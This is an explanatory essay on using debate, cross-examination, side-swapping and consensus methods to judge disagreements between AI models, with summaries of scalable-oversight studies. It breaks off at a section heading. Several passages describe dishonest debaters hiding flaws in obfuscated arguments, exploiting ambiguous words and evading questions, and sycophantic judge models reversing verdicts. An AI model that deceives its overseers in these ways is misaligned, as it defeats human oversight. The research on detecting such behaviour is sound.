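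Even then, a model can keep accepting a mistaken reason. People who return to their work after a month may notice that they misread something, but a new conversation removes only a model's record of its earlier answer, not the belief that produced it. The models that misunderstood "unsafe" in the Rust request would probably accept their reason for refusing every time they checked it, while the others would probably reject it. When two models disagree about a reason, the evaluator should check that reason independently.

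## Using debate and cross-examination to expose a mistake

When one model keeps defending a bad reason, the other may be able to explain the flaw, even to an evaluator who would never have noticed it alone. Debate is a structured way to do this. The goal is to narrow the models' dispute to a point small enough for a less capable judge to check.

### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a game between two AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, and developers train both to win as often as possible.

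Suppose the question is where you should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, you can choose Bali without comparing the beaches, the prices or the weather. The debate follows a single line of argument because each side picks the objection it considers most damaging.

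The narrowing is easier to see in a counting problem. There are 25 prime numbers up to 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. Bob asks her how many are in each half, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second, and she has to divide her 11 between 51 to 75 and 76 to 100. Because the total she is dividing is wrong at every step, at least one of her two new figures must also be wrong, and Bob can challenge that one. After about seven steps she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 91 is 7 times 13. A dispute about the first billion numbers would take about 30 steps.

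In symbols, let H be the judge's decision, x Alice's statement and y Bob's reply. Alice can win a two-statement debate on question q if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that she can say something that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add further statements and replies. Irving and colleagues prove that with enough statements and perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an impractically long time. Without Bob's objections, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers have short proofs.

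The proposal depends on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That is plausible in the prime number example, because Alice's false count must contain an error somewhere and Bob only has to point to it. It is less clear when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, since refuting one leaves the others intact. Judges may also reject a true statement because they already believe the opposite. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as something to test in each setting. They suggest asking for the judge's opinion after every few statements, because if it still swings back and forth at the end, the debate isn't working.

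"AI safety via debate" reports a test on pictures of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole picture, but the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. With six random pixels, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When one debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% if the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit in advance and could change the lie during the game.

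These arguments are about debaters trained to play almost perfectly. An evaluator who simply asks Gemini and Claude to debate the footbridge case can't assume either will find the other's worst mistake. If one debater is much stronger, it may also get away with claims the weaker one can't refute. Irving and colleagues avoid this imbalance by having a model debate a copy of itself. An evaluator could do the same with each model and compare the results.

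### Cross-examining a copy of the debater

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes how Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people, mostly on physics questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, before judges who found the physics confusing. Early debates didn't work reliably, even with smart judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters evaded questions by pretending not to understand them, calling them unclear, or asking new ones.

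Barnes and Christiano therefore made the debates more structured. Both sides had to break their answers into smaller claims, and each new round was about one disputed claim. But dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous words. Suppose one of them argues that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are actually only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater can answer a challenge to the first claim by listing 2, 3 and 5, or a challenge to the second by listing 5 and 7. Each claim is true on some reading of "between", but the total counts 5 twice.

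Cross-examination was meant to stop this. The opponent may question a copy of the debater from the moment it made the statement, before it knew which claim the opponent would attack. If the copy says that "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5, the second claim is false. If it says that both ranges include 5, adding them is a mistake. If copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

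Barnes and Christiano couldn't copy people, so they imitated copying with special rules, such as going back to an earlier point in the debate. An evaluator can easily copy a language model by pasting the transcript up to the chosen point into a new conversation. Suppose a model argues that pushing the stranger is wrong because it uses him as a means, but that pulling the lever is permissible. The evaluator can ask several copies what using someone as a means requires, without mentioning the lever or any objection. If some copies say the rescue must depend on the person's body and others say physical contact is enough, the argument has no fixed meaning yet. If they all give the same definition, the other model can apply it to both cases.

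Two copies of a model may give inconsistent answers by chance, so the evaluator should ask enough copies to see how much their answers normally vary. The question should also be simple and relevant to the argument, because even an honest model may give different answers to an obscure question.

Cross-examination may also reveal a problem with the question. While preparing arguments for wrong answers, Barnes and Christiano found that several of their physics questions were underspecified and that a reasonable case could be made for a second answer. They later had someone who hadn't seen the debate explain what a question meant. If two models argue about the wording of a question, the evaluator should also have someone who hasn't seen the debate clarify it, then ask both models the clarified question before continuing.

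### Flaws that neither debater can find

Even with cross-examination, dishonest debaters could win with what Barnes called obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors.

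Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he doesn't know which one. He has to guess, and Alice then divides the range he picks into ten smaller ones. After a few rounds, the judge will most likely be checking a true claim. Cross-examination doesn't help, because Alice doesn't know where the factors are either.

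As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, for every physics question they studied, a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a mistake that the opponent couldn't locate. To the judge, this looked much like a long honest argument, because in both cases one side insisted there was a mistake but couldn't say where. So if a model says the other's argument must be wrong but can't point to the error, the evaluator shouldn't count this as a loss for that model. The model may know from experience that the conclusion is false, as an expert often does, without having a short explanation for a layperson.

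The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025 no longer requires Bob, the estimator, to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. In the next round, she breaks that claim down and Bob estimates again. She earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she correctly says in which direction he was wrong. In most rounds, the protocol measures his error by checking whether his new estimates fit his previous one. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly.

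Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90% probability. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by only about one point. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding a mistake from both herself and Bob.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest Alice, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low and needs only somewhat more computation than she does. An honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to her own smaller claims and her argument is stable, meaning it isn't too sensitive to small errors in them. The original definition of stability contained an error that affected the main theorem, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

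### When a tiny change flips the answer

An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. When ρ is low, a small chance of error in each claim leads to only a small chance of error in the conclusion.

Suppose two models disagree about whether an inheritance tax reduces saving, and agree to accept whatever most of 99 published studies show. If 66 studies support the claim, 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, but if only 50 support it, one wrong study would be enough.

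| Argument | Claims that must be wrong to flip the conclusion | ρ | Highest chance of a flip if each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support it | 17 | 3.9 | 3.9% |
| 50 of 99 studies support it | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| A proof with 99 necessary steps | 1 | 99 | 99% |

With 50 supporting studies, a dishonest Bob can say that exactly one is wrong and that he doesn't know which. He then rates each study 98% likely to be right, while maintaining that the conclusion is certainly false. Even if all 50 studies are sound, Alice can show only that he is off by two percentage points on any one of them. With 66 supporting studies, he would have to say that 17 are wrong and rate each about 74% likely to be right, which is a much larger error for her to expose. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore covers the argument with 66 studies but not the one with 50,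 unless ρ is set very high, which makes her rewards tiny and training slow.

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice now also has to say which of her smaller claims are true. If Bob shows that her argument is more sensitive than the rules allow, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one of her claims at random for the next round. If she says that 66 studies support the main claim when the majority of all the studies are actually against it, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has at least a 26% chance of picking a false claim. If she says 50, his chance may be only 2%.

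Over d rounds, Bob's chance of exposing a false answer is at least 1/ρ^d. With three rounds and ρ = 4, that is one in 64, so about 190 repetitions would expose a false answer 95% of the time. Checking everything would mean examining nearly a million claims (99 × 99 × 99). This guarantee holds for every question, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can work with substantially fewer checks if it uses only the judge's answers and no knowledge of how the judge reaches them.

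An argument that fails the stability test can still be about a question with a definite answer. If exactly 50 of 99 studies support the claim, then most of them support it, and a reader can confirm this by checking all 99. Mathematical proofs are an even clearer case, because one wrong step invalidates a proof, yet nobody concludes that theorems are indeterminate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give such proofs in a form that a program like Lean can check, and use debate only for less exact claims.

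Indeterminacy in one part more easily affects the whole when the answer is sensitive to small changes. If 50 of 99 studies are counted as supporting a claim, but it is borderline whether one of them does, then it is also borderline whether most of the studies support it. If 66 were counted, 17 would have to be borderline to have the same effect. So when an answer depends on one delicate judgment, the evaluator should examine that judgment before calling the question open.

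Both protocols also assume that the debaters accept a common rule for combining the smaller claims, such as majority vote, and that the judge's answers to the final claims are correct. In moral disputes, the models often disagree about this rule. Two models can agree that pushing the stranger saves five people, kills one and uses him as a means, and still disagree about whether the last point outweighs the first. Checking individual claims would not settle that debate, and the theorems don't determine who should win.

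### What happened with real judges

Early experiments mostly gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. For example, both debaters could read a short story, while the judge had to answer a question about it from their arguments and quotations. In the first tests of this kind, in 2022, people debated for only one or two turns, and the debates didn't help the judges.

Debate did better in later studies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarizes three that compared it with consultancy, one by Michael and colleagues in 2023 and two by groups led by Akbir Khan and Zachary Kenton in 2024. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were more accurate after debates. Khan's group also found that judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reached a similar result by training models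 to win debates against copies of themselves. But Kenton's group found that when the judge had access to the same material as the debaters, debate could be worse than letting the judge answer directly. An evaluator of the footbridge case has the same material as the debaters, since nothing in the scenario is hidden.

Michael and colleagues asked their judges for probabilities so that judges left confused by the debate could say so. Evaluators should do the same, because a verdict of 52% means the debate exposed no decisive mistake.

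More recent experiments suggest that the choice of judge matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models. Debate helped people correct their judgments, but its effects on weaker models were mixed. In one setting it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance. The researchers accounted for what judges believed before the debate, because otherwise they couldn't distinguish a judge who learned something from one who already knew the answer.

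*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of oversight methods across four games. At a given gap in skill between the overseer and the supervised system, debate succeeded more often than the other methods, but all the methods, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### Letting the models change their minds

In a standard debate, neither model may concede, even if it realizes that it is wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its two models, called consultants, both aim to find the right answer. In each turn, a consultant reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, which is the premise, inference or sub-question that the disagreement depends on. It then updates its confidence, either keeps its answer or adopts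 the other one, and writes a new argument. The discussion stops when the consultants agree or after five turns. A weaker judge then reads the transcript and answers the question.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions from three difficult tests, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept the 620 cases where two consultants independently gave different answers and exactly one was right. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

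| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate explanations | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better consultant alone | 64.6% |

After a debate, the judges did about as well as chance at choosing between the two answers. They did better when the consultants explained their answers separately, without replying to each other. Disagreement resolution was better still, and beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of test, judge and consultants. The difference was statistically significant in eight of those 10.

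Always trusting the better consultant would have worked slightly better, but an evaluator without an answer key usually doesn't know which consultant is better. Jiang and colleagues also repeated the comparison on a subset of questions where each consultant was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations, so its advantage doesn't come only from one consultant being stronger.

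The benefit depended heavily on the consultants. It averaged 21.3 percentage points over debate for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 4.3 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On Humanity's Last Exam, the discussion between GPT-4o and Claude made judges less accurate. Judges who read it were right in only about 38% of cases, compared with about 57% for judges who read two separate explanations and 63.6% for Claude alone. Claude must often have given up a correct answer or failed to persuade GPT-4o of it. With this pair, debate also worked slightly better than disagreement resolution for the stronger judges, who may learn more from an argument between opponents.

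### When the models agree on the wrong answer

A run can end with the consultants agreeing on the right answer, agreeing on the wrong one, or still disagreeing. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 607 of 619 completed runs ended in agreement. The judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607, so it hardly acted as a check. Its accuracy across these runs was 63%, which implies that more than a third of the agreements were on the wrong answer.

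Agreement is therefore weak evidence that the models have found the right answer, even when the question has one. It may just mean that one model changes its answer easily. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its moves, going from wrong to right in 50% and from right to wrong in 36%. Kimi K2 Thinking changed its answer in only 35% of its moves. The models' reported confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because it was often about as high for both.

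An evaluator can guard against this by keeping each model's original answer and reading the turn in which one of them switched. If the model names a specific error in its earlier reasoning, the evaluator can check whether the error is real. If it only says the other model's argument is convincing, the switch shows very little. The evaluator can also repeat the discussion in new conversations to see whether the same model always switches, and for the same reason.

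This evidence all comes from questions with one known right answer. Jiang and colleagues note that natural disagreements don't always have one, and they excluded such cases. On an open question, a consultant can still only keep its answer or adopt the other's. If models agree as readily on such questions as they did in the experiment, about 98% of discussions will end with a single answer, which the judge will almost certainly accept. The evaluator would then conclude that the model that switched had made a mistake, even though both answers were defensible.

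Lasting disagreement isn't a reliable sign of an open question either. It occurred in 12 runs of the experiment, and in all 12 one answer was right and the other wrong. It might be much more common on open questions, but testing that would require running the same procedure on questions known to be open. Debates on contested questions also have the problem of persuadability, since a judge's verdict may depend on which model argues which side.

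Irving and colleagues suggest a rule that could help. Under it, the judge rewards a debater who admits that a question can't be settled and can defend that claim. Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. If judges accept such admissions too easily, debaters will always claim that nothing is certain, and debate will become useless. In the footbridge case, the evaluator could let either model argue that both verdicts are defensible and require the other to give a reason that rules one of them out.

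The crux may be more useful to the evaluator than the verdict on any kind of question. If two models' dispute about an inheritance tax comes down to whether the tax reduces saving, the evaluator can look at the studies. If their dispute about the footbridge case comes down to whether it is ever permissible to kill one person as a means to saving five, the debate has shown exactly where they disagree but hasn't exposed a mistake.

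## What a debate shows when neither answer is wrong

In most debate experiments, the judge has to name a winner. If two models debate the footbridge case and both answers are defensible, the judge will still pick one, and can usually justify the choice with a good argument from the transcript. A single debate therefore can't show that the losing answer was wrong. Checking the debaters for false statements may not help either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can steer a judge by how it frames truthful evidence.

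The evaluator can learn more by having the debaters swap sides and argue again. If one answer is better supported, it should keep winning whoever defends it, but if the verdict depends on skill in arguing, the more skilled debater will win on either side.

### Swapping the sides

Suppose a strong and a weak advocate debate the footbridge case 40 times. Side X says that pushing is not permissible and side Y says that it is. Each advocate argues each side 20 times, and each side speaks first in half of the debates. Three judges might decide them as follows:

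| Judge | X wins with the strong advocate | X wins with the weak advocate | All wins for X | All wins for the strong advocate | Persuadability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 36 | 24 | 0.10 |
| B | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 20 | 32 | 0.30 |
| C | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Judge A nearly always chooses X, even when the weak advocate defends it, so the merits seem to decide. Judge B chooses X and Y equally often but usually sides with the strong advocate, so the advocate decides. Persuadability measures how far a judge's verdict depends on who argues a side rather than on which side is argued. Suttle and Lillis calculate it as

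p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials. For judge A this is |24 − 16| / 80 = 0.10, and for judge B it is |32 − 8| / 80 = 0.30. The maximum is 0.5, when one advocate wins every time.

Judge C has the lowest score but is the worst of the three, because C decides by tossing a coin. A low score is reassuring only if the judge also consistently favors one side.

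The score is also imprecise with so few trials. If the judge tossed a coin, one advocate or the other would win at least 24 of 40 debates about 27% of the time, so judge A's score of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. A split of 32 to 8 would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand.

The score also depends on the advocates. Two equally skilled advocates will each win about half of the debates even if the judge is very easy to persuade, so the evaluator needs a pair with a known difference in skill. Both should have the same word limit, because some judges reward length. In preliminary experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic that could write freely soon dominated by producing long replies.

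### Hard legal cases

Suttle and Lillis applied this measure to 15 appellate decisions in which at least one judge dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, covering both sides of every case. In each trial, a judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. The advocates didn't reply to each other, so this was simpler than a full debate.

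The study used 20 judge set-ups, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The advocates influenced all 20. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 70% of trials on average. DeepSeek's chat model was the most easily swayed by the strongest advocate, while Gemini 3 Pro sided with that advocate in 66% to 73% of trials.

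Being swayed isn't always a fault, since a strong advocate may raise a point the judge would otherwise have missed. To test this, the researchers had an advocate model argue against itself and gave only one side the arguments that lawyers had used in the real case. That side did better in all eight comparisons, winning 51% to 68% of trials, so the judges were responding at least partly to legal substance. But they also responded to something that human experts didn't see. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the better one in only 100. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the judge models found it the least persuasive advocate.

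An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by giving both advocates the same list of points to use. If the stronger advocate still wins whichever side it argues, its presentation is probably responsible.

These results don't show that the cases were open. Suttle and Lillis deliberately left out easy cases, so nobody knows how often the same judges would have followed the stronger advocate to a plainly wrong result. They also didn't test senior lawyers or human judges, so the models' persuadability can't be compared with theirs. It is also unclear whether models are more persuadable when they know less about the law. They probably know more American than Irish law, yet in 34 of 40 comparisons they were more persuadable on the American cases, although most of the differences between countries could be due to chance.

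### Judges that only look independent

Suttle and Lillis warn that a judge can look hard to persuade for two reasons. It may have formed its own view of the case, or it may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one and be guessing or favoring a position. In their main experiment, the small model GPT-5 nano, set to minimal reasoning, had the lowest average persuadability of all. Three further tests suggest that its low score didn't come from independent judgment.

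One test reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. GPT-5 nano then changed its verdict in 58% of trials, about as often as if it had tossed a coin, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 11%. Eight of the 20 judges also significantly favored the party in one position, either first or second.

Another test was to look at each case separately. A judge with its own view should prefer one party in most cases, whoever argues for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a statistically significant preference in 11 to 13 of the 15 cases, depending on the set-up, but GPT-5 nano had one in 6 to 8.

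The third test removed one of the advocates. Each judge decided the case without any arguments, then read only an argument for the opposite result. GPT-5 nano changed its verdict 82% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 7% to 11% of the time. GPT-5 nano had resisted the stronger advocate only because the opposing argument also swayed it.

The one-sided test needs a new conversation that doesn't contain the judge's earlier verdict. In one set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 11% of the time when it saw only the facts and the opposing argument, but 55% of the time when the conversation also contained its own earlier verdict. The researchers attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. If a judge changes its verdict when the evaluator challenges it, the change may therefore be weak evidence about the argument.

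### Debaters with views of their own

Debaters usually have a position on a moral question before they start debating it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the result in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion and asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to answer each one five times. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when the wording changed. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose one of the two positions.

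All four were more persuasive when they defended the answer they had given beforehand. This can bias the side-swap test. If both advocates answered X beforehand, X always has an advocate that agrees with it and Y never does, so X could win 36 of 40 debates partly for that reason. Using the two models that disagree avoids this problem, because each argues for its own view in half of the debates and against it in the other half, so neither side gets the advantage more often.

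An evaluator can't correct for this advantage by having another model rate the arguments. When GPT-5 compared a model's arguments for and against that model's own view, it rated the arguments against as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The evaluator should also assign the sides and hide the judge's opinions from the debaters. When the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with the debaters, they often chose to defend the judge's view instead of their own.

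Although the debaters differed in skill, the verdicts were fairly stable. Each question received 24 judgments in debates where both sides wrote at the same time, and on average 84.5% of them favored the same position. Random verdicts would average about 58%. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a large part, but they hadn't measured them. The questions may also explain some of the stability, because a good debate judge would always reach the same verdict on those that weren't open, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have or whether a judge should take a bribe.

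When the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying, the judge favored the second speaker in nearly every pairing. It is therefore better for both debaters to write each round at the same time and for the judge to see the arguments in both orders.

### Letting the judge call a tie

A judge who doesn't have to name a winner could in principle recognize an open question. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues tested this in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) on about 900 questions chosen because people disagree about them. The questions included 43 moral dilemmas on which at most 70% of respondents gave the same answer, unsolved questions such as whether parallel universes exist, and matters of taste such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music.

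The researchers tested five models in several roles. In one, the model answered a question directly and could call it debatable. In two others, it judged either a pair of short essays, one for each side, or a three-round debate between two copies of itself, and could call a tie. The table shows how often two of the models chose the neutral option.

| Questions | Model | Answering directly | Comparing two essays | Judging a debate |
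|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | GPT-4o | 84% | 39% | 30% |
| Moral dilemmas | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 3% | 1% |
| Unsolved questions | GPT-4o | 80% | 2% | 27% |
| Unsolved questions | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% | 0% | 7% |
| Matters of taste | GPT-4o | 97% | 22% | 63% |
| Matters of taste | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85% | 6% | 27% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku called 92% of the unsolved questions debatable, then named a winner in 93% of the debates about them. A winner is therefore very weak evidence that a question has one right answer, even when the judge could have called a tie.

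On unsolved questions and matters of taste, the models called even fewer ties when they compared two essays without any debate, so the low number of ties after debates doesn't show that debating made them more certain about the questions. A judge can also consider a question debatable and still pick a winner because one side argued better, as teachers do when they mark a school debate. In line with this, Radharapu and colleagues observed that judges paid more attention to reasoning and presentation than to the position.

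Each judge called ties about as often when other models did the debating, so the rate seems to depend mainly on the judge. Among the exceptions to the overall pattern, the small model Llama 3.1 8B became more neutral after debates on some tasks, going from 10% to 59% on a set of ambiguous language problems. All five models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers also concede that some of their questions may not be open, such as whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures.

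An evaluator who wants a verdict on the question should ask the judge whether either debater gave a reason that rules out the other answer, and what that reason was. The judge can then reply that neither did, and if the judge says yes, the evaluator has a specific reason to check. Asking which debater was more convincing encourages the judge to rank the debaters instead.

Judges can also use a neutral verdict too often. In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had models debate 500 real claims that professional fact-checkers had labeled. A third model, the moderator, could call a claim supported or refuted, or say that the evidence was insufficient or conflicting. One claim was that the premier of the Australian state of Victoria had sold water rights to China. Both debaters relied on inference, and the moderator correctly answered that there wasn't enough evidence either way.

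A moderator based on Llama 3.1 8B, with no special training, wrongly answered "not enough evidence" for 9.4% of the claims that should have had a different label, and "conflicting evidence" for 26.2%. Without a debate, the same model made these mistakes 4.5% and 12.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that the moderator avoided contradicting either debater. After they trained it on debates with known verdicts, the rates fell to 2.0% and 1.5%, and its overall accuracy rose from 53.4% to 72.0%. These error rates don't show how often the trained moderator still recognized claims that the evidence left unresolved, because a judge that never gave a neutral verdict would also bring both rates to zero.

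### Letting a debater argue that the question is open

In the experiments above, the judge could choose a neutral option, but each debater still had to defend one answer. On an open question, this forces both debaters to claim too much. Under the rule that Irving and colleagues suggested, a debater could earn a reward by correctly arguing that both answers are defensible. Nobody appears to have tested this rule, so the case for it rests on reasoning about the debate's design.

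The scoring determines whether a losing debater could abuse the rule to escape defeat. Suppose a win earns one point and a loss earns none. On an open question, a debater that defends its assigned answer has about a 50% chance of winning, so it averages about half a point. If a successful claim that the question is open also earned half a point, the debater could never gain by making it. If the claim earned a full point, the debater would gain whenever the judge was more than 50% likely to accept it.

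A debater with a wrong answer can also try for the same full point by claiming that the question is open. If it has a 20% chance of winning the debate, it gains by making this claim whenever the judge is more than 20% likely to accept it. Honesty is therefore the best strategy only if the judge accepts such claims on more than half of open questions and on fewer than 20% of questions like this one.

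Taking away a point for every rejected claim makes the judge's task easier. The two thresholds then rise to 75% and 60%, so the false claim wouldn't be worth making even to a fairly gullible judge. But an honest debater would also stay silent unless it was confident that the judge would agree.

To make the claim harder to abuse, the evaluator should also require the debater to make it in its opening statement, before it knows how the debate is going, and to give a reason for each answer. Its opponent can then win by naming a fact, a step of reasoning or an accepted norm that rules out one of the answers. In the footbridge case, a debater might say that saving the most lives supports pushing and that the ban on using people as means supports not pushing. The opponent would have to show why one of these principles doesn't apply or must give way, not just repeat the other.

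The advocates' skill can influence this debate too, so the evaluator should again swap their roles, with the strong and the weak advocate each arguing that the question is open in half of the debates.

### Using questions with known answers as controls

When the stronger advocate wins whichever answer it defends, the question may be open, or the judge may be too weak to see which answer is right. Debates on that question alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the evaluator has to repeat the test with the same judge and advocates on control questions whose answers are known.

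*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* offers a template for such controls. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair. Judges gave their answer and their confidence in it before and after the debate.

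The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they still chose the false statement about 42% of the time, on questions that all had a right answer. If such judges split evenly on the footbridge case, the evaluator would have no reason to conclude that the question is underdetermined.

Good controls should be similar to the disputed question in form and difficulty. For a moral dilemma, the evaluator can often make one by changing a single fact. If the stranger on the footbridge is too light to stop the trolley, pushing him kills one person and saves nobody, so it is wrong on either principle. A competent judge should reject pushing him even when the strong advocate defends it.

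The evaluator also needs control questions designed to have no single right answer. For example, the advocates might have to argue about whether a seller should deliver on Monday or Tuesday when the contract allows both and nothing else favors either day. Without such controls, the evaluator wouldn't know how the judge behaves when neither side is wrong.

Suppose the advocate decides the result on 2 of 20 controls with a right answer and on 12 of 20 open controls. If the disputed question seemed equally likely beforehand to be open or not, and the advocate decides the result there too, the probability that it is open rises to 12 / (12 + 2), or about 86%. With a weaker judge, the advocate might decide 10 of the controls with a right answer and 12 of the open ones, and the probability would rise only to about 55%. Both estimates depend on the controls resembling the disputed question. If the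 controls are easier, the judge will look more capable than it is, and the evaluator will call too many questions open.

If X keeps winning no matter which debater argues for it, that doesn't prove Y is wrong. The judge may have favored X from the start, as Claude 3.5 Haiku perhaps did in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. The evaluator should therefore record the judge's answer before the debate, repeat the test with judges from other developers, and check the judges' reasons for ruling out Y.

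Even with a good judge, the test doesn't separate evidential underdetermination from normative indeterminacy. In the dispute about who had the green light, a judge with only two equally credible witnesses might also side with the better advocate. The evaluator can add an invented recording that shows the first driver had the green light. If the same side then wins whoever argues for it, the original dispute was about a missing fact. The footbridge scenario already stipulates its facts, so if the result there still depends on the advocate, what is missing is more likely to be a principle for weighing those facts.

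## Testing whether the answers fit one answer key

A debate covers one question at a time, but an evaluator with several models and many questions of the same kind can also compare the answers across all of them. A model that makes occasional slips will differ from the others on scattered questions, while models that follow different principles will repeatedly split into the same groups. Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, can help distinguish these patterns without an answer key.

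### Estimating a key that nobody has

Anthropologists often ask people questions that they can't answer themselves, such as which kind of manioc is growing in a garden, and they don't know which people are well informed. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both the answers and each person's knowledge from the replies alone. The method works because people who know the answers agree with each other, while people who guess agree only by chance.

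The model assumes that one answer key applies to all respondents, that they answer independently, and that each respondent's competence is the same on every question. Competence, written D, is the probability that a respondent knows an answer instead of guessing it.

Suppose two respondents with competences D₁ and D₂ answer yes-or-no questions. With probability D₁D₂ both know the answer, so they agree. Otherwise at least one of them guesses, and they agree half the time. The share of questions on which they agree is therefore

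m = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / 2,

which gives D₁D₂ = 2m − 1. This is their agreement corrected for chance. It is 0.8 for two respondents who agree on 90% of the questions, and 0 for two who agree on 50%, since coin tosses would match as often.

Two models give only one such figure, which isn't enough to calculate two competences. Three models give three figures, enough to calculate the three competences but not to check whether one key fits. The evaluator therefore needs at least four models.

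The estimated key gives more weight to competent respondents. If a respondent with a competence of 0.8 answers "true" and one with a competence of 0.2 answers "false", the probability that the correct answer is "true" is 86%.

Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. Their estimates of the students' competence, made without the real key, correlated at 0.93 with the competence calculated from it, and their estimated key was right on 39 questions. A key estimated from only four of the students, two of them weak, was still right on 37.

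### Six models in two camps

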